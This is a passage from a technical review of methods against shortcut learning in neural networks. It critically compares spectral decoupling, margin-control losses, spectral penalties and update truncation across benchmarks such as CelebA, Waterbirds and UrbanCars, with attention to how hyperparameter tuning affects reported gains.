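*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) gives a theoretical case in which the assumption holds. It analyses a spectral form of contrastive learning, in which the features are eigenvectors of a graph that links similar images. The background, which is the shortcut here, occupies an earlier eigenvector than the class if images that share only their background are more strongly linked than images that share only their class, and a later one if they are more weakly linked.

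### Shrinking the spectrum during training

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, propose a penalty that works almost in the opposite way. Let Φ be the matrix of last-layer features, and add to the loss

λ₁‖Φ‖\* + λ₂‖Φ‖²_F.

The nuclear norm ‖Φ‖\* is the sum of the singular values, and the squared Frobenius norm ‖Φ‖²_F is the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm can push small singular values to exactly zero, leaving the network with fewer feature directions. Wen and colleagues expect the spurious directions to disappear because core features should be more strongly related to the label. But the nuclear norm alone may also discard one of two correlated core features, such as a bird's head and its wing. Adding the Frobenius term penalizes the network less for spreading the signal over both than for concentrating it in one.

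An experiment tested the idea on synthetic regression data from three training environments and a new test environment. The last layer was fixed, and the two penalties reduced to L1 and L2 penalties on each feature's weight. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Penalty | Squared error, new environment | Core features with zero weight | Spurious features with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.9 | not reported | not reported |
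| L1 | 12.8 | 49% | 68% |
| L1 and L2 | 11.8 | 35% | 56% |

Both penalties cut the error by about four-fifths. The combination had the lowest error, but the difference from L1 alone is small compared with the standard errors of about 4. The combination also left 44% of the spurious features with non-zero weights, compared with 32% under L1. It still performed slightly better on average in the new environment because it also kept more of the core features.

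Wen and colleagues also report better worst-group accuracy on real data. Their evidence of what the network uses is a set of heat maps for a single photograph of a waterbird on land, in which the penalties shift attention from the background to the bird. The nuclear norm penalty does not directly distinguish the bird from the background. If the background produces the largest singular value and the bird's wing a small one, the penalty will remove the wing first. The network can also reduce the penalty without changing its predictions by shrinking all its features and enlarging the last layer's weights, unless another penalty restrains those weights.

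### A spectral loss that uses shortcut labels

The position of the shortcut need not be guessed if the training data are annotated for it. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use such annotations to find a direction associated with the shortcut. On CelebA, they average the features of all the men and of all the women and take the line between the two averages. Their spectral loss is

variance of the features along this line / total variance of the features.

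They compare it with an "inv" loss, which reduces the distance between the average features of men and women within each hair colour. They added each loss to plain training and to four existing methods for reducing shortcut learning. Learning from Failure (LfF), Just Train Twice (JTT) and DebiAN change the weights of training examples, while DFR refits the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA from a single training run for each setting.

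| Training method | No added loss | Spectral loss | Inv loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 38.3% | 39.5% | 61.1% |
| LfF | 50.9% | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| JTT | 75.7% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| DFR | 79.6% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DebiAN | 66.5% | 46.7% | 77.2% |

The spectral loss reduced the paper's main bias measure the most. With plain training, it lowered the measure to 0.025, compared with a three-run average of 0.404 without an added loss. For two classes, this measure is the squared cosine of the angle between the line joining the averages for the two genders and the line joining the averages for the two hair colours. However, the spectral loss barely improved worst-group accuracy in plain training and lowered it with all four other methods.

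The composition of CelebA helps explain this, since about 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. Even if a network gave men and women with the same hair colour identical average features, the average for all women would lie closer to the blond average, and the line between the gender averages would run in the same direction as the line between the hair-colour averages. The spectral loss would then suppress the hair-colour signal that the classifier needs. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to such a loss of useful information and acknowledge that their bias measure has the same confounding. The inv loss avoids this confounding by comparing men and women within each hair colour.

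Checkpoint selection may also have contributed to the near-zero result for JTT. With a stronger penalty, the inv loss also gave a worst-group accuracy of zero with JTT, but a different checkpoint from the same run gave 73.9%. Each setting was run only once, so the exact differences in the table are uncertain, but the spectral loss scores more than 20 points below the inv loss throughout.

*BiasFlow* also examines what the features still contain, in an experiment averaged over three runs. A network trained with GroupDRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy. When the researchers froze its features and trained a new last layer on the original, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as for features from plain training (40.0%). Adding the inv loss to GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy with the new layer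 to 64.1% and lowered the accuracy of a gender probe from 92.5% to 72.2%. Gender was therefore still partly readable from the features, even though the inv loss had used labels to target it.

### Removing the minor directions of a fine-tuning update

Whitening and the regulariser of Ghanooni and colleagues assume that shortcuts occupy dominant directions. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion for language models. They compare each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning on a classification task and decompose the difference:

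Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base) = *U S V*ᵀ

They keep only the largest singular values of this update and add the reduced update back to the base model. This requires no further training.

They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, including CivilComments and MultiNLI. For each combination, they considered only versions that lost less than two points of overall accuracy and chose the one with the smallest accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. The gap shrank in all 12 combinations, by 23% to 68%. They claim up to a fivefold reduction in the abstract, but a 68% cut is only about threefold. The best versions kept 5% to 20% of the singular values. In the detailed comparison on CivilComments, keeping the smallest values or a random selection gave a worse balance between accuracy and gap.

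Truncation itself needs no group labels, but finding the version with the smallest gap does. The reported reductions are therefore what a user could achieve by using group labels to choose how much to remove.

Discarding most of an update also moves the model back towards its base version, which may never have learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii show this with film reviews by adding a marker to every negative review in the training set. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and was right on only 51% of a balanced test set. As they removed more of the update, accuracy rose to 87%, close to the base model's 88%, and the gap almost vanished. They acknowledge that the improvement on the other datasets may come partly from this return to the base model. Their comparisons do not include shrinking the whole update by a constant factor, which would help to separate the two explanations.

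### Large in the data, small in the weights

The two positions can both be right because they concern different matrices. A feature covariance matrix measures how much a classifier's inputs vary, whereas the singular values of Δ*W* measure how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response to an input of fixed length. If a feature varies a lot, a small change in its weight is enough to have a large effect.

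Suppose a core feature takes the values +1 and −1 and a shortcut takes the values +10 and −10. Fine-tuning gives the core feature a weight of 1 in one output of a layer and the shortcut a weight of 0.1 in another. Both outputs then vary between +1 and −1, so the two features have equal influence on the next layer. The shortcut's variance is 100 times larger than the core feature's, so it is the dominant direction in the data. But the singular values of the update are 1 for the core feature and 0.1 for the shortcut, so truncation would remove the shortcut first.

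The example shows only that the two findings are compatible. Sun and Troitskii have not measured which features the minor directions of their updates respond to, and they propose a different explanation, in which fine-tuning stores the task's broad patterns in the large components and weaker, less consistent regularities in the small ones. The raw singular values do not resolve the question either, because they look almost the same for all the datasets, including the film reviews, where the marker was the only thing to learn.

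Studies also disagree about where spurious information lies in the spectrum of features. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Spectral Disentanglement and Enhancement* that in models trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, task-relevant information tends to occupy a small subspace, while noise and spurious correlations fill most of the remaining dimensions. If that is true of a given model, flattening its spectrum would amplify the spurious directions relative to the useful ones. Lim and colleagues' maps for Waterbirds suggest the opposite, since the components with the largest NTK eigenvalues focus on the background. Researchers need at least some examples with shortcut labels to find out which description fits a particular network.

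## Benchmark gains and the part played by tuning

SD and margin control need no shortcut labels in the training data, but researchers used such labels to get the best benchmark results, by choosing the penalty settings, the learning rate and when to stop training. In the 2021 and 2023 papers that introduced the methods, both achieve much higher worst-group accuracy than plain cross-entropy training. But careful tuning also improves plain training a great deal, so the size of the gain depends on how well the baseline is tuned.

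### SD on CelebA

*Gradient Starvation* tested spectral decoupling on CelebA with a ResNet-50, using the setup and code of Sagawa and colleagues. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | no | 94.61% ± 0.67 | 40.35% ± 1.68 |
| SD, settings tuned for each class | no | 91.64% ± 0.61 | 83.24% ± 2.01 |
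| LfF | no | not reported | 81.24% ± 1.38 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 91.76% ± 0.28 | 87.78% ± 0.96 |

Spectral decoupling (SD) more than doubled worst-group accuracy, raising it by 43 points, and lowered average accuracy by three points. The worst-group gain is too large to be due to chance, given ten runs and standard deviations of about two points. GroupDRO was 4.5 points better than SD.

The SD result comes from the variant with class-specific settings. The researchers kept the four values with the best worst-group performance, which they could measure only by knowing which of the blond people were men. They point out that GroupDRO needs explicit information about the shortcut, which most practical tasks do not provide, but their search for SD's settings needs that information too.

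### Three datasets, with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues compared all four margin-control losses with plain training and with two two-stage methods, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC), which use a first network to guess which examples belong to the minority groups. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT on CivilComments. For every method, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay and also varied the method's own settings.

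The first comparison used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group test accuracy over two random seeds.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 72.8% ± 9.4 | 70.8% ± 2.4 | 60.1% ± 0.4 |
| CNC | 81.1% ± 0.6 | 68.0% ± 1.8 | 68.8% ± 0.2 |
| JTT | 75.2% ± 4.6 | 71.7% ± 4.0 | 69.9% ± 0.4 |
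| marg-log | 82.8% ± 1.1 | 78.2% ± 1.9 | 68.4% ± 1.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4% ± 0.6 | 78.6% ± 1.1 | 69.6% ± 0.4 |
| SD | 81.4% ± 2.5 | 80.5% ± 1.4 | 69.9% ± 1.1 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% ± 2.2 | 75.9% ± 3.4 | 67.8% ± 2.8 |

Every margin-control loss did better than plain training on every dataset, by about 5 to 10 points. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, SD's advantage of nearly 10 points is several times the standard deviations. The CelebA result is much less certain because SD's advantage is 8.6 points and the baseline's standard deviation is 9.4. With two runs, that standard deviation means the plain-training results were at least 13 points apart, so the better one reached at least 79%, about as high as σ-damp. Two seeds are also too few to rank the four losses.

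In the second comparison, the researchers chose settings and stopping points without group labels. They used label-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 57.5% ± 5.8 | 69.1% ± 2.1 | 60.7% ± 1.5 |
| CNC | 67.8% ± 0.6 | 60.0% ± 8.0 | 61.4% ± 1.9 |
| JTT | 53.3% ± 3.3 | 71.7% ± 4.0 | 53.4% ± 2.1 |
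| marg-log | 74.2% ± 1.4 | 77.9% ± 0.3 | 66.8% ± 0.2 |
| σ-damp | 70.8% ± 0.3 | 74.8% ± 1.6 | 65.6% ± 0.2 |
| SD | 70.3% ± 0.3 | 78.7% ± 1.4 | 67.8% ± 1.3 |
| σ-stitch | 76.7% ± 0.6 | 74.5% ± 1.2 | 66.0% ± 1.0 |

All four losses still beat plain training, CNC and JTT on every dataset. This is the better test of a method meant for unknown shortcuts, and margin control does relatively well in it. However, SD's worst-group accuracy falls from 81.4% to 70.3% on CelebA, compared with only about two points on the other two datasets. Plain training's accuracy on CelebA falls further, from 72.8% to 57.5%, so SD's lead over it grows to 12.8 points.

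The make-up of the validation data probably explains much of the difference between datasets. Only 5.7% of the blond people in the CelebA training set are men. If the validation set has similar proportions, a ten-point gain on blond men raises label-balanced accuracy by less than 0.3 points, which random variation between runs can easily hide. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of each class appears against the unusual background, so a ten-point gain on waterbirds on land raises label-balanced accuracy by 2.5 points. The researchers selected Waterbirds models without group labels, but the validation set's creators had used their knowledge of the shortcut to balance it. The CelebA result is therefore a better guide to what happens when nobody knows the shortcut.

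Puli and colleagues argue that selecting by validation accuracy should work in principle, because when the core feature determines the label, only a classifier that relies mainly on that feature can reach the highest accuracy. CelebA does not fully meet this condition because some of its hair-colour labels are wrong. Its validation data also contains so few blond men that a classifier can fail on them and still come very close to the highest accuracy.

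### How far a plain baseline can rise

Plain training of a ResNet-50 on CelebA reaches a worst-group accuracy of 40.35% in *Gradient Starvation* and 72.8% in the first comparison by Puli and colleagues. The lower figure is close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for standard training. The higher one is the best result from a search over learning rate, weight decay and stopping point, guided by group labels. Spectral decoupling scores about the same in both papers, at 83.24% and 81.4%, so its advantage shrinks from 43 points to 9 almost entirely because the baseline improved.

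In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned the baseline even more thoroughly. (One of them, Mohammad Pezeshki, is also the first author of *Gradient Starvation*.) For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method. They ran each combination five times and used validation worst-group accuracy to choose the combination and the stopping point. The table gives some of their worst-group test accuracies.

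| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 79.7% ± 3.7 | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 61.3% ± 2.0 |
| JTT | 75.6% ± 7.7 | 85.6% ± 0.2 | 67.8% ± 1.6 |
| Sampling both classes equally often | 82.9% ± 2.2 | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 67.5% ± 0.6 |
| Cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller | 79.9% ± 3.3 | 82.4% ± 1.7 | 51.2% ± 3.0 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 69.9% ± 1.2 |

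On Waterbirds, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with plain training, five points above the best margin-control result of Puli and colleagues and almost 15 above the latter's plain baseline. The difference between the two baselines is larger than the gain from any of the four losses. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent and trained their best plain Waterbirds networks in batches of four for about 257 passes through the data, while Puli and colleagues used Adam and batches of 128 for 100 passes. SD might also have done better under the Youbi Idrissi procedure, but neither paper tested this.

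The competing methods are also sensitive to tuning. JTT scored 71.7% on Waterbirds in one paper and 85.6% in the other. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that CNC scored lower on Waterbirds in their tests than in its original paper. They explain that the original result needed unusually strong weight decay in the first stage, chosen to make the first network rely on the shortcut, whereas they used the same learning rate and weight decay for both stages. This kept the number of settings comparable between methods, but margin control therefore beat a weaker version of CNC on that dataset.

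Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested selecting models by average validation accuracy, which does not require group labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the three datasets above and MultiNLI, fell by 15.6 points for plain training, 19.7 for JTT, and 13.1 for equal sampling of the classes. Someone who does not know the shortcut therefore cannot count on reaching the high plain baselines, and the same is true of SD's best figure on CelebA.

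### Learning rate and weight decay as implicit margin control

Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA under plain training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. They argue that large values of both can have an effect similar to a margin-control loss, because they make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing and keeps the network far from the max-margin solution.

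They support this with the loss curves of two plain training runs on CelebA. The run with the larger learning rate and weight decay reached 72.8% worst-group accuracy, 20 points more than the other. Its best network came after 13 passes through the data, when the average loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. If every example had this loss, all the margins would be about 0.71, which is also the final margin under SD with λ = 0.46 in the original notation. In the other run, the minority groups had a higher loss than the majority groups and therefore smaller margins.

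The curves fit the explanation but do not establish it. Average losses can be similar when individual margins are not, and changing the learning rate and weight decay affects more than margins. Thirteen passes is also well short of the full 20, and stopping early itself limits margins. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined early stopping and weight decay together. When they considered only networks trained to the end with weak weight decay, average worst-group accuracy over their four datasets fell by 9.4 points for plain training and by 6.5 points for training with equal sampling of the classes. These results show that limits on training matter, but not whether they work by keeping the margins equal.

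### Another explanation for large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied the learning rate on its own. They mostly trained networks at a constant rate, without weight decay, until the networks classified every training example correctly. They tested on data where the shortcut had no relation to the label. In one of their datasets, Double MNIST, each image contains two digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit is a shortcut that matches the label in 97.5% of the training images. A ResNet-50's test accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% across learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1.

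The effect was smaller on photographs. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a Swin Transformer, a more recent image network, ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% depending on the learning rate. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the paper describes gender as the core feature and hair colour as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual task.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to larger logits, whereas Puli and colleagues attribute it to limiting logit growth. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut and gets the minority examples wrong. A large learning rate makes the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these wrong answers. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so the minority examples soon dominate the loss, as if they had been given more weight.

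For example, suppose that 5% of the examples are in the minority, and the network gives every majority example a margin of 2 and every minority example a margin of −2. The minority then accounts for 47% of the total loss and 28% of the total slope of the loss, which determines how strongly it influences the parameters. If all the logits double, the minority's share of the loss rises to 92% and its share of the slope to 74%. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that the ratio of minority loss to majority loss grows exponentially with the scale of the logits.

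In experiments with a ResNet-18, accuracy correlated strongly across learning rates with the largest share of the batch loss that minority examples reached during training. This supports the explanation that the dominance of minority examples improved accuracy, but a correlation cannot establish that it was the cause.

Barsbey and colleagues also tested the equal-margins explanation directly, in their supplement. They divided the average loss on majority examples by the average loss on minority examples, a ratio that would be 1 if the losses were equal. On Double MNIST, the ratio was 9.5 × 10⁻³ with a small learning rate and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ with a large one. On Colored MNIST, the ratios were 3.9 × 10⁻³ and 3.4 × 10⁻³, respectively. On both datasets, the losses were more unequal with the large learning rate, the opposite of what Puli and colleagues saw on CelebA.

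This is good evidence that a large learning rate can help without making margins more equal. It does not rule out the original explanation for CelebA, because the training conditions differed. The better CelebA run combined a large learning rate with strong weight decay and stopped early, while the networks in the new test had no weight decay and trained until they fitted every example. Both explanations could be right under different conditions, since both mechanisms give minority examples more influence on training relative to the majority. Under either explanation, a plain network with a poorly chosen learning rate is a misleading baseline. Barsbey and colleagues recommend large learning rates as a strong baseline for any new method against spurious correlations.

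### Class-specific settings and class imbalance

Tuning the learning rate cannot account for all of the gain from margin control, because Puli and colleagues also tuned it for their plain baseline. But their margin-control losses had another advantage, because they used class-specific settings that also correct for class imbalance. That correction alone can raise worst-group accuracy without changing how much the network uses the shortcut.

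The probability threshold at which a classifier switches classes indicates how strong this correction could be. For an idealised model with unlimited data, giving both classes equal total weight under plain cross-entropy lowers the rare class's threshold from 0.5 to its share of the data, which is 0.149 for blond hair on CelebA. Puli and colleagues searched over target logits of −1, 0 and 1 for one class and between 1 and 3 for the other, with a fixed penalty strength. If the second class is the rare one, the formula for SD's threshold gives values from 0.5 down to 0.21 across this range. Tuning the target logits could therefore lower the threshold most of the way to its value under full class balancing.

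The settings chosen in *Gradient Starvation* lower this threshold only to 0.465. Any larger correction would have to come from the unequal margins that these settings produce on the training images.

Neither paper compares SD with plain cross-entropy trained on classes sampled equally often. This baseline needs no group labels during training, and the results of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it would have been hard to beat on CelebA, where it reached 82.9%, compared with 83.24% for SD in *Gradient Starvation*. The 0.3-point difference is far smaller than the standard deviation of either result, and both teams used worst-group accuracy to choose their settings.

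The gain from class balancing varied by dataset. On CelebA, equal sampling added only 3.2 points to the tuned plain baseline, which is within the variation between runs, so most of the rise from 40% came from tuning. It added 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 6.2 on CivilComments. The CivilComments gain is large compared with SD's 9.8 points in the other paper, although the two papers may define the groups differently. Balancing the classes by discarding examples worked much less well and lowered the CivilComments result to 51.2%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this can remove many examples from the worst group, which has few to begin with.

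*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) compares DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer using data balanced by group, with last-layer retraining that does not balance the groups. Averaged over four datasets, retraining without any balancing reached 76% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, and balancing the classes alone raised this to 94%. Much of the apparent protection against a shortcut on these benchmarks can therefore come from correcting the class proportions.

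### How much tuning margin control needs

Puli and colleagues argue that margin control makes tuning easier. On CelebA, they compared the methods at eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Plain training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy at only two, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% at all eight. This is their best evidence that the losses do something a well-chosen learning rate does not, because they also help at settings where plain training does badly.

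However, each margin-control result in this comparison is the best over the loss's own settings, which the researchers chose separately for every combination using group labels. For SD and marg-log, they chose from 12 pairs of target logits. Plain training had no such settings to tune and no correction for class imbalance. The comparison therefore shows that margin control is less sensitive to learning rate and weight decay, but only after someone has tuned the penalty.

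A larger search also gives a method more chances to find a setting that happens to score well on the validation data. SD had 96 possible settings on the image datasets, from 12 pairs of targets and eight combinations, while plain training had eight. The larger search cannot explain the whole gain, because σ-damp had only three pairs of temperatures to choose from and still beat the baseline by 6.6 points on CelebA, 7.8 on Waterbirds and 9.5 on CivilComments.

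Training with margin control takes no longer than training with plain cross-entropy. One pass through CelebA took about 20 minutes with either on a single GPU, compared with 80 minutes for JTT and 180 for CNC. If every setting ran for the full 20 passes, the hyperparameter search for one seed on CelebA would take about 53 hours for plain training, 160 for σ-damp, 640 for SD, 1,300 for JTT and 3,800 for CNC. Margin control therefore takes much less time to tune than the two-stage methods, but the search for SD or marg-log takes twelve times as long as the search for plain training.

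## Independent tests on other data and on several shortcuts

Independent researchers have tested SD on medical images, coloured digits, photographs and questions about images, with more mixed results than in the original papers. SD improved accuracy on images from an unfamiliar hospital and on photographs of cars with two misleading cues, but it made almost no difference on several other datasets. A limited search found no independent tests of σ-damp, σ-stitch or marg-log, so the rest of this section covers only SD.

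### Prostate tissue from other scanners and hospitals

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) trained networks on microscope images from Helsinki University Hospital to tell cancerous from benign prostate tissue. Five networks used SD with λ = 0.01 and no weight decay, and five used weight decay instead. All ten trained on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard way to make a network tolerate variation. The researchers chose λ using other patients from the same hospital, so images from outside the hospital did not influence the choice.

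They then measured accuracy on four sets of images, each less like the training data than the one before. SD's advantage over weight decay was 0.35 percentage points on the first set, 1.0 and 3.6 points on the next two, and 9.5 points on the fourth. The first three sets came from Helsinki and covered two scanners and a later group of 60 patients. The fourth came from Radboud University Medical Center and contained only 5,655 image tiles, so the largest gain was measured on a single small outside dataset.

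Much of that gain seems to come from tolerance to colour variation. Laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and the strength of the stain varies. When the researchers adjusted the Radboud images to match the Helsinki colours, the networks trained with weight decay gained 7.5 points but remained about 2 points behind SD networks given the unadjusted images. In simulations, SD also helped when the images were blurred or the eosin was weaker, but not when the haematoxylin was weaker.

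These gains are useful, but they provide little evidence about shortcut learning. All the training images came from one hospital, so the network could not use that hospital's staining to predict the diagnosis. Unfamiliar colours can cause errors even in a network that never used colour to predict the label.

### A planted shortcut and a real one

To test SD on an actual shortcut, Pohjonen and colleagues blanked out 16 small squares in 25% of the benign training tiles and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so the squares were associated with benign tissue. In the test images, every cancerous tile had squares and no benign tile did. Control networks were trained on images that all had squares, so the squares did not help distinguish the two classes.

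| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous tiles classified correctly | Benign tiles classified correctly (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% | 98.1% |
| SD | 83.7% | 71.5% | 95.9% |
| Control, weight decay | 87.5% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

SD closed about two-thirds of the gap to the control, but the researchers tuned its settings on the test images and present the result only as a demonstration of what the method can do. The simple penalty with a single λ brought no improvement. Only the variant with separate settings for each class worked, after extensive tuning, and small changes to those settings greatly reduced accuracy.

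The gain may also come from a lower threshold for predicting cancer. The SD networks found more cancerous tiles but also raised more false alarms. If the penalty acts on a single logit, as in the founding paper's CelebA experiment, the chosen settings lower the threshold from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.39. A lower threshold helps on a test set where the squares make every cancer look benign, even if the network relies on the squares as much as before. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions did not differ significantly between SD and weight decay.

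The researchers also trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. One training set contained images of patients with and without the disease from the same medical centres. The other added more than 100,000 images of patients without it, all from one centre in Valencia. A network could classify most of this larger set just by recognising where an image came from.

Pohjonen and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, on images from other sources. For the X-rays, they chose the settings on data that resembled the training set, as someone unaware of the shortcut would have to do. Adding the Valencia images lowered AUROC by 0.065 with weight decay and by 0.067 with SD, and they conclude that SD could not mitigate this bias. They also claim that SD scored higher overall, but the scores given in their text are higher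 for weight decay. They nevertheless recommend SD for every neural network intended for clinical use, which goes further than this result supports.

### The same average on CelebA, with different errors

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared SD with plain training and six other methods on three datasets. They chose every method's settings by validation accuracy, with rare and common groups weighted equally. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-18 once per method. For SD, they kept the class-specific target logits from *Gradient Starvation* but retuned the penalty strength. They settled on λ = 10 for both classes, more than 100 times either original value, so good settings may not carry over from one implementation to another.

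SD had the highest average accuracy over the four groups, just ahead of GroupDRO, but the two methods had different accuracies on individual groups.

| Training | Blond men | Blond women | Dark-haired men | Dark-haired women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 42.8% | 83.3% | 99.3% | 95.9% | 80.3% |
| SD | 73.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| GroupDRO | 80.0% | 92.1% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 88.5% |

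With spectral decoupling, both blond groups improved and both dark-haired groups got worse. A classifier that predicts "blond" more often would show the same pattern.

A rough calculation can separate such a shift from a weaker effect of gender. Suppose the logits in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. We can then use a group's accuracy to calculate how many standard deviations its average logit lies from the decision threshold. The averages for blond women and blond men are 1.15 standard deviations apart under plain training, 1.20 under SD and 0.57 under GroupDRO. For dark-haired women and men, the distances are 0.72, 0.62 and 0.02, respectively.

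On this estimate, SD moved the threshold and left the effect of gender almost unchanged, whereas GroupDRO reduced the effect of gender. The estimate assumes bell curves, and each figure comes from a single run. Shrestha and colleagues also observe that the methods they tested improved accuracy on blond hair but lowered it on the other class.

### Six or seven shortcuts at once

For the same study, the researchers built Biased MNIST, in which a network must recognise a handwritten digit among other shapes. Seven properties of each training image are correlated with the digit, including its colour, its position and the background texture. Each property takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time. In the test images, none of them gives any information about the digit.

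SD reached 41.3% accuracy on the test images, slightly below the 42.0% from plain training. LfF, which also needs no shortcut labels, reached 56.6%. SD narrowed the accuracy gap between images with the digit's usual colour and images with a different digit colour from 35.9 to 33.1 points, but it widened the corresponding gap for texture colour from 25.5 to 32.3 points.

The study's test with a growing number of biases increases only how many are labelled for the methods that use labels. All seven biases are always present in the images, and SD doesn't use those labels, so its result stays the same. The test therefore doesn't show how SD performs as shortcuts accumulate. Every method lost accuracy when the researchers raised the strength of the correlations from 50% to 90%.

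Here too, SD and nearly all the other methods did best at one combination of learning rate and weight decay and much worse at others. Puli and colleagues had found margin control relatively insensitive to these settings on CelebA, but this advantage did not appear on Biased MNIST. The researchers also selected CelebA models using validation data that ranged from favouring the rare groups to exaggerating the training set's imbalance. They report large swings in accuracy on blond men for several methods but give no figure for SD in their discussion.

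The third dataset, GQA-OOD, consists of questions about photographs, and its minority groups are questions with unusual answers. SD scored 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for plain training, in a single run. The dataset has more than 1,800 possible answers, and the researchers note that it is unclear how to choose separate SD settings for so many classes.

A year later, *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022), by the same team, included SD in tests of a new network design on three datasets. The first is a harder version of Biased MNIST with six shortcuts, each matching the digit in 95% of the training images. The second, COCO-on-Places, shows objects pasted onto misleading backgrounds. The third, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), shows actions such as climbing in typical surroundings in the training images and in different surroundings in the test images. The table gives average accuracy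 over five runs on data where the training correlations no longer hold.

| Network and training | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-18, SD | 37.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| OccamNet, plain | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |
| OccamNet, SD | 55.2% | 39.4% | 52.3% |

On the standard network, SD made no difference beyond the variation between runs. Adding it to an OccamNet, which is designed to use as few layers and image regions as it can, lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on Biased MNIST. *OccamNets* does not explain this drop. It may occur because SD reduces the network's confidence, which OccamNet training uses to weight some examples and image regions.

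The theory helps explain why the standard network showed no gains. The equal-margins argument depends on having training examples that break the spurious correlation, and BAR's training set contains no exceptions to the correlation between action and surroundings.

Some training images in Biased MNIST have a spurious property that doesn't match the digit, but their other properties can still indicate the right one. If the six properties vary independently, at least four of them match the digit in 99.8% of the training images. A network that combines them can therefore give nearly every image a large margin without recognising the digit's shape.

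### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car on a background with a second object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images.

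When the researchers gave GroupDRO labels for the background only, the drop in accuracy on images with an unusual object grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. With labels for the object only, the drop on images with an unusual background grew from 15.4 to 31.4 points. With both sets of labels, neither drop was larger than under plain training.

The study also tested SD, which did not cause this effect on UrbanCars. The table shows how far accuracy falls below accuracy on data with the same correlations as the training set.

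| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| SD | 15.0 points | 3.6 points | 36.1 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |

Spectral decoupling greatly reduced the effect of the object but left the effect of the background unchanged. On images where both cues mislead, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 61.2%, the best result among methods that had no information about the type of shortcut, including JTT and LfF. Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, did much better by training on images with altered backgrounds and objects, which requires knowing what the shortcuts are.

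A shift in the decision threshold probably doesn't explain SD's gain here. A model that predicted "urban" more readily would do better on urban cars in country surroundings but worse on country cars in urban surroundings, and the measure covers both. UrbanCars therefore provides the strongest independent evidence that SD can weaken a shortcut. However, the table gives no standard deviations, and the researchers chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data with shortcut labels.

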